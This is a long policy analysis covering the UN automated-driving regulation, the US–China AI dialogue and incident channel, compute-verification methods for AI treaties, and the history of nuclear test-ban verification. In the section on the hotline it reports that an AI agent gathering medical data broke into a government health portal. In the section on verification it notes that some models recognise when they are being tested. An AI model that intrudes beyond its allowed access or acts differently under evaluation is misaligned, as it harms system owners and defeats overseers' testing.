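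The forum is still working on recognition. In October 2026 the European Commission suggested harmonising how authorities audit safety management systems and recognise the resulting certificates (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If audits differed widely, a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority.

The 1998 agreement gives manufacturers no such access to foreign markets. A company that satisfies American regulators gains no right to sell its vehicles in China, even if Chinese officials apply the same global text. China is turning that text into a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements and standardised test scenarios. The standard was already going through approval in June, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026).

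American regulators have committed to less. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A party that decides it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. In July 2026, NHTSA instead began updating its voluntary guidance on subjects including safety cases and safety management. It is taking comments until July 2027.

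Consumer Reports worries that, without independent review, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance, which represents carmakers, objects instead that the rules on safety management regulate companies' internal processes, whereas American vehicle standards traditionally cover vehicle performance. It still supported adoption in Geneva, but opposed any American version that conflicts with the existing system. Its support therefore depended partly on the US government being free to omit parts of the regulation.

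### When the rules take effect

Published accounts give different expected dates for the rules to enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly a month after publication, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026. Guichard told AFP that he expected January 2027.

Guichard's date is correct for the 1958 agreement. In a formal notice to its members dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft. It will count as adopted, and take effect, unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object within six months. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The shorter estimates may come from confusing the start of the six months with the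 end.

The version under the 1998 agreement has no equivalent date. It entered the treaty's global registry on the day of the vote, and each country now follows its own legislative timetable.

### The disputes left until last

Drafters put square brackets around wording they have not yet settled. Some brackets remained when GRVA adopted the two drafts in January and when the full forum discussed them in March. Many were trivial, such as blanks for the regulation's number. The more substantial ones mostly concerned data.

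Governments had not decided, for example, whether vehicles must record images of a triggering event. Experts on data recording agreed to require them, with the same 14-second interval in both texts. In February the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain also submitted a joint proposal on how to record "detected objects" and how precise the data should be (GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026)). The drafters removed another bracket, around a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, without changing the number. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour stops in about three and a half seconds.

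At the last meeting before the vote, in May, experts added the agreed content of an earlier paper, which the drafting group had forgotten to include. They also considered a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until July.

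The animal proposal came closest to a dispute over values, but it did not divide the three powers. The other late disputes were about engineering and drafting. But session reports are brief and polite, so they may omit arguments that delegates had in private. The drafters also avoided one possible dispute over values by letting each country interpret "competent and careful".

Technical work continued after adoption. In October, Britain listed about 20 flaws in the text, including an illogical definition of a "critical occurrence" and several undefined terms. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The drafting group has a mandate for another three years. Its members could accept an imperfect text because they knew they would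 meet again to correct it.

### What the vote says about values and rivalry

The agreement is good evidence that the three powers can write detailed safety rules for an AI system together, despite their different political values. All three share the same technical text, and members of the 1958 agreement that use type approval recognize each other's approvals under it. China and the EU are giving it legal effect, which no government has done with the summit declarations.

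Rivalry between the US and China did not prevent the regulation either. American and Chinese officials co-chaired the drafting group. At the time, Sidley notes, the US Department of Transportation described its work on automated vehicles as part of "a race with China to out-innovate". SAFE (2026), an American policy group, calls the sector a key arena in the global race to set AI standards.

The American position also looks odd beside the country's statements and votes elsewhere. In January 2026 the American representative told GRVA that her country was proud of the work. The following month, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI and rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit. Evidently it doesn't object to every UN body. WP.29 does technical work that the United States can decline to apply, and American industry takes part in it directly.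 The American Automotive Policy Council, a trade association, was one of the drafting group's four secretaries.

The American vote is stronger evidence of agreement than a signature on a summit declaration, although voluntary guidance may be the only domestic result. American officials spent years negotiating specific duties that other countries will enforce against American manufacturers abroad, so they had more reason to object to a bad rule than a government has to object to a sentence about "trustworthy" AI.

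### Which conditions hold for frontier models

Agreement was easier for self-driving vehicles for several reasons. Governments already agreed on the harm they wanted to prevent, since a broken leg counts as an injury in every country. This is only partly true for frontier models, because all three powers want to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons but disagree about political content. Harm from frontier models is also harder to measure. Vehicles produce a steady record of minor crashes and near misses, which regulators can use to tighten a loose standard before many people die. With a model that can help with a biological weapon, regulators might get no warning until somebody uses it.

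There were also trade reasons to agree. The European Commission recommended a vote in favour partly because common rules would help exports and provide economies of scale (European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026)). American carmakers hoped the regulation would open foreign markets and reduce the cost of meeting different rules. This resembles the game in which both players gain from a common test. American AI developers have a similar reason to want one test for the United States and Europe. The trade incentive is much weaker between the United States and China, given Washington's export controls. For the most capable models, each government may gain more from getting ahead than from making it easier for companies to sell in both countries.

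The drafters also had an established forum, in which the same governments had negotiated about vehicles for decades and already had a treaty for countries that would not recognise foreign approvals. Frontier models have no comparable forum. The ISO/IEC committee on AI has set no test for dangerous capabilities, the network of government testing institutes excludes China, and China's new AI organisation does not include the United States or the EU. Governments could create a forum, but the vehicle rules took 11 years even with one in place, and AI developers release new frontier models every few months.

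Finally, each country kept control of its own market. That was probably essential for Washington and Beijing, since both have stayed out of the treaty that includes mutual recognition. Governments could easily copy this arrangement for frontier models by agreeing on a test and setting their own limits, but it would protect them less well. If China approves an unsafe car for its own roads, people in other countries are not at risk from it. But if a developer in any country publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere can download it and use it to attack computers in other countries. National limits work well for chatbots' political answers, which mostly matter where people read them, but poorly for capabilities that can cause harm abroad.

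A single case cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, because the vehicle negotiators had all of them. They may soon face a problem that frontier models already pose. Some companies now use one AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing when to brake. In October 2026 Japan warned the drafting group that such "end-to-end" systems make it hard to see why a vehicle acted as it did, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of a crash. It proposed that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules.

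## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have no established forum for AI like the one for vehicles, so their talks on AI risk have depended mostly on meetings between presidents. Since 2024 these talks have produced a shared position on nuclear weapons, a plan for regular discussions and an agreement to warn each other about AI incidents, but no safety standard.

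### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, President Biden and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks of AI and its global governance, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. They issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry.

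In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this position, which makes it firmer than most of what followed. But neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the statement required little of them, and it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

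Biden left office two months later. President Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, starting with Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when they agreed in principle to revive the AI talks. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that summit and finds that both promised "strategic stability," which Washington presented as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

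The AI talks resumed in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that this was the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, during which the two leaders agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

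### A hotline without a definition of an incident

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which CCTV News points out was an encrypted telegraph link. The two governments agreed to build it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened it that August. Both wanted it despite their different political values, because neither would gain from a war that began by mistake.

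The AI channel has a similar purpose but is defined in much less detail. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood the channel was already running. But in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

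A hotline between governments can work only as quickly as companies find and report incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. OpenAI noticed this only during a review in August, and told Australia on 10 September. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might have suspected an American attack, and Washington couldn't have explained what had happened until OpenAI found out.

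The two governments would also have to decide whether to report every unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a government system or only those that cause damage. Reporting more incidents would give earlier warning, but a rival would also learn something from each alert about the weaknesses of the sender's models.

### Whether the November session took place

The September agreement set the next exchange for November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

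There is no clear evidence that a separate session took place. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention one, and neither does AsiaOne's report on Bessent's 20 November television interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Neither account describes a testing method that the two sides shared.

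### The American and Chinese accounts compared

Each government published its own list of results for September. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Berkowitz summarises, and the Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). For November, the table compares Trump's and Bessent's remarks with Xinhua's account of the meeting.

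| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology (September)** | The two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI", with no agreement about the name |
| **Regular talks (September)** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| **Warnings (September)** | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
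| **Testing (November)** | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | No mention of testing |
| **Human control (November)** | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
| **Regulation (November)** | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation | Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks |

The September texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump himself wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it, as Al Jazeera reported in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Chinese officials kept saying "AI", and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting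 uses "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's remarks.

The two names are unlikely to cause a dispute about what the agreement covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so taken literally, the American text might exclude today's models. But the White House uses the term for AI in general, and Chinese negotiators presumably know this.

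The old uncertainty over how to translate *anquan* also affects Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. The People's Daily website translates it as "security risks", while Xinhua's text on the Chinese government's website gives "safety risks".

The disagreement about regulation is more important. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's position is easier to hold because he didn't propose any specific limit that China would have to accept.

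### The understanding on military decisions

The claim that Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI comes from Bessent. He told CNBC that the two leaders wanted people to have a part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview, he said neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

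These versions have different consequences. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle without human approval would break a rule that covers "any military decisions", but it might be allowed under a rule that covers only major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

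Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't confirm it. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is general enough that it could apply equally to a chatbot. China has publicly endorsed a military commitment before, when it confirmed the narrower Lima statement about nuclear weapons. Until it also confirms this understanding, the understanding is best treated as an American report of a private conversation.

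Even a confirmed promise of human involvement might not prevent accidents. CCTV News recounts a CNN report about an American patrol at sea, in which an intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the intelligence and discovered the mistake. A rule that required only "human involvement" would not guarantee this kind of check by a second person, because the analyst's involvement alone could satisfy it.

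### New chip restrictions in the same week

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most powerful one Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips.

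Bessent saw no contradiction between restricting chips and agreeing on safety. He thought the promise about military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This reasoning can justify a narrow promise that leaves both countries' capabilities unchanged, but a limit on frontier models would be harder to justify because it might reduce the American lead.

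Neither leader offered to slow AI development, and Al Jazeera reported that both had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to do so. They announced no shared test and no capability level that would trigger action. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, although analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

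The restrictions also affect how Chinese commentators interpret American offers to talk. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. They expected more American controls and argued that these would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. On the American side, a White House memo before the May summit accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

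### The case that rivalry is the main obstacle

The US and Chinese governments both want people to stay in control of AI, want warning of serious incidents, and worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks. If values were the main obstacle to an agreement, the two governments should have had more trouble settling on these shared aims, which supports the argument that rivalry is the obstacle. Trump's stated reason for resisting guardrails was American leadership, not an objection to Chinese values or doubt about the science.

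The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, takes a similar view of the whole relationship in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). It concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and it expected future meetings to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. The AI agreements since then fit that prediction well.

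Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the argument more formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger increases when the teams see one another as enemies, because each then considers losing almost as bad as an accident. This can happen even if all the teams care equally about safety.

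In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is only slightly behind has a stronger reason to cut precautions than a team that doesn't know its position. Countries that exchange test results without also agreeing on limits could therefore make a race worse. This conclusion assumes that the first team to succeed gets a very large reward. If several countries could benefit from powerful AI at about the same time, they would have less reason to cut precautions.

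Foreign competition is only one of Trump's reasons for opposing many AI rules inside the United States, so his administration might still reject a binding international standard even if China stopped competing. But it would then have less reason to restrict chip exports or keep its tests secret, and a voluntary common test would probably be much easier to negotiate.

### The reply that mistrust comes from political differences

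Rivalry is stronger between some capable countries than others. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that a large British nuclear arsenal worries the United States less than a handful of North Korean weapons. Americans worry less about Britain because they expect it to use its power in ways they can accept.

AI follows the same pattern. CAISI tests models jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, and leaders at the G7 discussed giving trusted partners access to advanced American models. On this view, values block an agreement with China indirectly, by determining whom a government regards as a rival.

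Political systems also affect how much outsiders can find out. CNN could report the American military's mistake about the ship, and Chinese state television could repeat it. A Chinese journalist would have far less freedom to report a similar mistake by China's armed forces. American officials therefore have reason to expect cheating in China to be harder to discover. Chinese officials can reply that openness doesn't make the United States reliable, since a new president can cancel a predecessor's AI policy on the first day in office.

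This reply convincingly explains where much of the mistrust comes from, but it doesn't show that the two countries must resolve their political differences before they can agree. Fudan University was hopeful after the May summit, arguing that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The Soviet and American governments also signed arms treaties while each rejected the other's political system.

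Much depends on what each side fears. Better verification could reassure American officials if they fear that China would break an agreement. It wouldn't help if they fear what China would do with powerful AI even while keeping every promise, because the conflict would then be about values. American policy reflects both fears. The fear of cheating matters more for a narrow rule, such as a ban on releasing a model that can design a biological weapon, while the fear of how China would use powerful AI matters more for any rule that would let China catch up.

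### What each side would have to reveal

If the two governments agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and how they were being used. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40 per cent. At that rate, about 29,000 chips could reach the limit in 100 days. If a country had three million such chips, a hidden group that size would be only about 1 per cent of the total.

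Such a group of chips might use around 40 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, and many ordinary data centres use as much. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth, but a training run produces no comparable signal that a distant instrument could reliably identify.

Under an agreement to test models before release, inspectors would need access to the model, the test and the results, as well as evidence that the company had released the model they had tested. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, could provide that evidence without revealing the weights. The fingerprint would change whenever the company altered the weights, so inspectors would need a rule about which changes required another test.

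The tests are sensitive too. A good test of hacking ability can reveal how to attack real software, and the American benchmark for frontier models is classified. A government that shared its hardest test might help a rival's hackers, but the other side would learn little from the results of an easy one.

### Three methods of checking

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify compliance with AI rules. Most of these methods depend on computing power, because chips are physical objects that people can count. The three main methods would work best together.

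| Method | What it could establish | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip reporting** | Who owns advanced chips and where they are | Smuggled chips, undeclared production and remote users | Sales records exist, but they are incomplete |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Whether the declared chips and power supplies are there | Secret sites and what the chips are calculating | Possible now if governments allow it |
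| **Records of training runs** | How a company used its chips | Work on unmonitored chips | Mostly research and early designs |

**Chip reporting** would start with manufacturers' sales records. Each country would declare its chips, and later their sale, transfer or destruction. Current records appear to be far from good enough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Connected in one place, 140,000 modern chips could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in about three weeks.

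American export controls make this method harder in the long run. Chips that China designs and makes itself don't appear in Nvidia's sales records, so a count would depend on Chinese factories disclosing their production records. Remote access is another problem, because inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. The November restrictions on overseas data centres were meant to address this.

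**Inspectors** could check a country's declarations by counting chips, comparing the number with the building's power supply and looking for undeclared equipment. But they could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a dangerous model or predicting the weather. Inspectors allowed to examine the software could find out more, but they might also steal it. Military data centres would be especially difficult to include, and excluding them would leave an obvious place to cheat.

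**Training records** are meant to show what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, and that the company should keep a record of its training run. Repeating the whole run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an inspector would repeat small parts of it and check whether the results matched the saved fingerprints.

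Sampling makes this practical. If a company secretly used 2 per cent of its monitored chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 150 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used for the run. This assumes the company can't tamper with the records, and sampling can't detect chips in a building the inspectors don't know about.

Research from 2025 suggests that the technology for secure records isn't ready for a treaty. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of specialists, Aidan O'Gara and colleagues found that chips could in principle report how much computing a training run used, but they listed unresolved questions about how to build such mechanisms and called for more research. James Petrie and colleagues proposed a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip inside a secure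 enclosure. Such a design has to survive years of attack by a government that owns the building that houses it and can take the equipment apart.

Promises to test models also have a weakness. The 2026 International AI Safety Report noted that some models recognise when they are being tested, so an inspector could confirm that a company had followed the agreed procedure and still get a misleading result. Rules based on computing power avoid this problem, but computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

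### Why better technology would not be enough

Verification creates a political problem that engineers can reduce but probably can't remove. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. When no method can do both, rivals may reject an agreement that would otherwise benefit them. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in several historical cases, including the Cold War.

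A list of AI data centres used to prove compliance could also serve as a list of targets for hackers or missiles. Records of a training run could reveal methods that a competitor would like to copy. American officials who already accuse China of stealing models would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, and Chinese officials would likewise be reluctant to admit American ones.

Better technology could make the bargain easier by revealing less, ideally only whether a training run had stayed below the limit. But both governments would have to trust the device, and chips already arouse suspicion. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed that advanced chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door.

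A Chinese regulator who suspects a location tracker is unlikely to accept an American monitoring device in every data centre, and American officials wouldn't rely on a Chinese one. Engineers from both countries could design the device together and let each side take random samples apart. But they would have to share details of how advanced chips work, and American export controls restrict much of that information.

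## The nuclear test ban and the dispute over detection

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar verification problem when they tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963. The leaders of all three countries apparently wanted a ban, but they argued mostly about whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. This makes the talks the clearest precedent for a technical dispute blocking a treaty, though evidence that has emerged since 1963 complicates the case.

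### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study how to detect secret tests before diplomats discussed a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in Nevada the year before, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.)

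Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, because they release radioactive debris or send sound waves over long distances. A deep underground test can be detected from far away only by its seismic waves, which are similar to those from earthquakes. The experts hoped to tell the two apart by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. But with a small event, background noise can hide the first movement, and Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five stations.

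The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest blast it had to identify. American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise limit of five kilotons, and the conference recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events of that size unidentified each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

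In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for CIA staff, the agency's Herbert Scoville wrote that many in the American delegation had suspected the Soviet Union of wanting a system it could evade. But Soviet scientists pressed for the more sensitive one-kiloton standard. They also accepted inspection in principle and 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more. Scoville concluded that Moscow had no intention at that time of testing in secret. The experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to qualify, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

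### New data and the big hole

The agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that underground tests in Nevada the previous October had produced weaker signals than expected. They said the recommended network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion.

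The evidence for this was thin. Only two of the eight explosions in the series gave usable data, and fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded them were calibrated well enough to measure their size. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists put the true number of such earthquakes in the two countries at about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated what a good network could detect.

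Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then suggested that a country could deliberately hide a test. If it exploded a bomb inside a very large underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex without crushing, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A 30-kiloton bomb could look roughly like a blast of 100 tons. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice. They also asked why a country that wanted a ban was spending money on ways to break it.

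Small chemical explosions later supported the idea, though the effect was weaker than Latter had predicted. The practical difficulty was digging the hole. American engineers planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons and expected the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity. A country trying to cheat would also have had to keep the digging secret.

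A second group of experts met in late 1959 to discuss the new data but could not agree on conclusions. It attached separate American, British and Soviet statements to its report. Some Soviet objections were weak, such as the claim that the Americans had used the wrong type of seismometer, but the Soviet criticism of the scattered measurements was more substantial.

### How many inspections a year

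Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the smaller the blasts a treaty covered, the more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its scientists equated with 19 or 20 kilotons. It wanted to inspect a share of the unidentified events above that level, which would have meant about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

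Both governments misunderstood what this limit meant. Magnitude 4.75 later proved to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the ground transmits the shock better. The proposal would therefore have restricted Soviet tests far more than American ones. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March 1960, on condition that all three countries also suspended smaller tests, but it rejected the inspection quota.

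| Period | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| **Early 1960** | About 20 | No figure |
| **July 1960** | About 20 | 3 |
| **Late 1961** | 12 to 20 | None |
| **December 1962** | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| **Early 1963** | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The gap was even narrower than this suggests. Burr and Montford (2003) found in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them.

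Khrushchev may have believed that he had already met the American demand. He thought the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary in any case, and that he had offered two or three only to reach an agreement.

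Whether the remaining gap mattered depends on how many seismic events stayed unidentified. By August 1962, better earthquake records had lowered the American estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. If there were 12 and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would visit the right one 67 per cent of the time with eight inspections, 42 per cent with five and 25 per cent with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious events but might still find nothing, because the debris from a deep test stays in a small volume of rock. Three inspections would have looked generous if the governments had known how few events would remain unidentified once methods improved.

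### A treaty without underground tests

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea, and he dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The Limited Test Ban Treaty does not provide for inspections or international monitoring. Each country relied on its own instruments, which could detect most tests in the three banned environments well enough. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border.

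The exception for underground tests caused some trouble, since these tests sometimes leak. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how American officials identified Soviet leaks as "technical violations," while both governments avoided accusing each other in public. The agreement survived partly because neither side insisted on perfect compliance.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Leaving out what is hardest to verify can make a treaty possible, but governments may then move the activity to where the treaty doesn't apply. An AI agreement limited to large, visible data centres could likewise lead governments to move AI development to smaller or hidden ones.

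### Better detection and the 1996 treaty

The 1959 dispute greatly increased American funding for seismology. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, and the panel that examined Latter's theory recommended about $18 million. The government also paid for a standard network of about 125 stations, most of them abroad. The first-movement method proved unreliable, but in the early 1960s researchers found a better one, which compares the waves an event sends along the earth's surface with those it sends through the interior. Relative to the interior waves, the surface waves are much stronger for earthquakes than for explosions. By the late 1960s, this and other improvements had given the United States the monitoring ability it had wanted in 1963, without any stations in the Soviet Union.

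The two countries' scientists later worked on the problem together. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement between a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Two years later each government measured an explosion at the other's site. These measurements helped with an old dispute about a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By Richards and Zavales's formulas, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like about 470 kilotons to someone who assumed Nevada's geology. American officials had made some allowance for the difference, but many seismologists thought it too small. Washington had accused Moscow of probable violations, and the scientific error added to the mistrust.

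Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Its monitoring system was designed to have 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had recommended in 1958, but to be much more sensitive. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than one kiloton.

The treaty still isn't in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications were missing at the end of 2023, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which had just withdrawn its own. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents still doubted that monitors could detect very small or muffled tests. Better seismology could address that doubt, but not their other argument, that the United States might need to test again to be sure its weapons worked.

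### Whether science was the real obstacle in 1963

The official American explanation was technical. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, says a comprehensive treaty was "impossible" in 1963 because the two governments disagreed about verifying an underground ban. Richards and Zavales also think the general belief that seismology was inadequate did a lot to prevent a treaty that the leaders themselves favoured. The American offers support this view, because Washington asked for fewer inspections after it lowered its estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes.

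Burr and Montford agree that verification was a critical obstacle, but the documents they collected show that people also had reasons to resist that more accurate seismometers would not have changed. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

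Mistrust also delayed research that could have settled the technical question. The United States planned underground nuclear explosions to improve detection, but the Soviet Union suspected they would be disguised weapons tests. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, recount that in July 1960 the United States offered to use old bombs from a shared pool and let each side look inside them. This would have shown the Soviet Union secrets that the United States kept from most of its allies. The Soviet Union refused to contribute any bombs, and the United States postponed the explosions.

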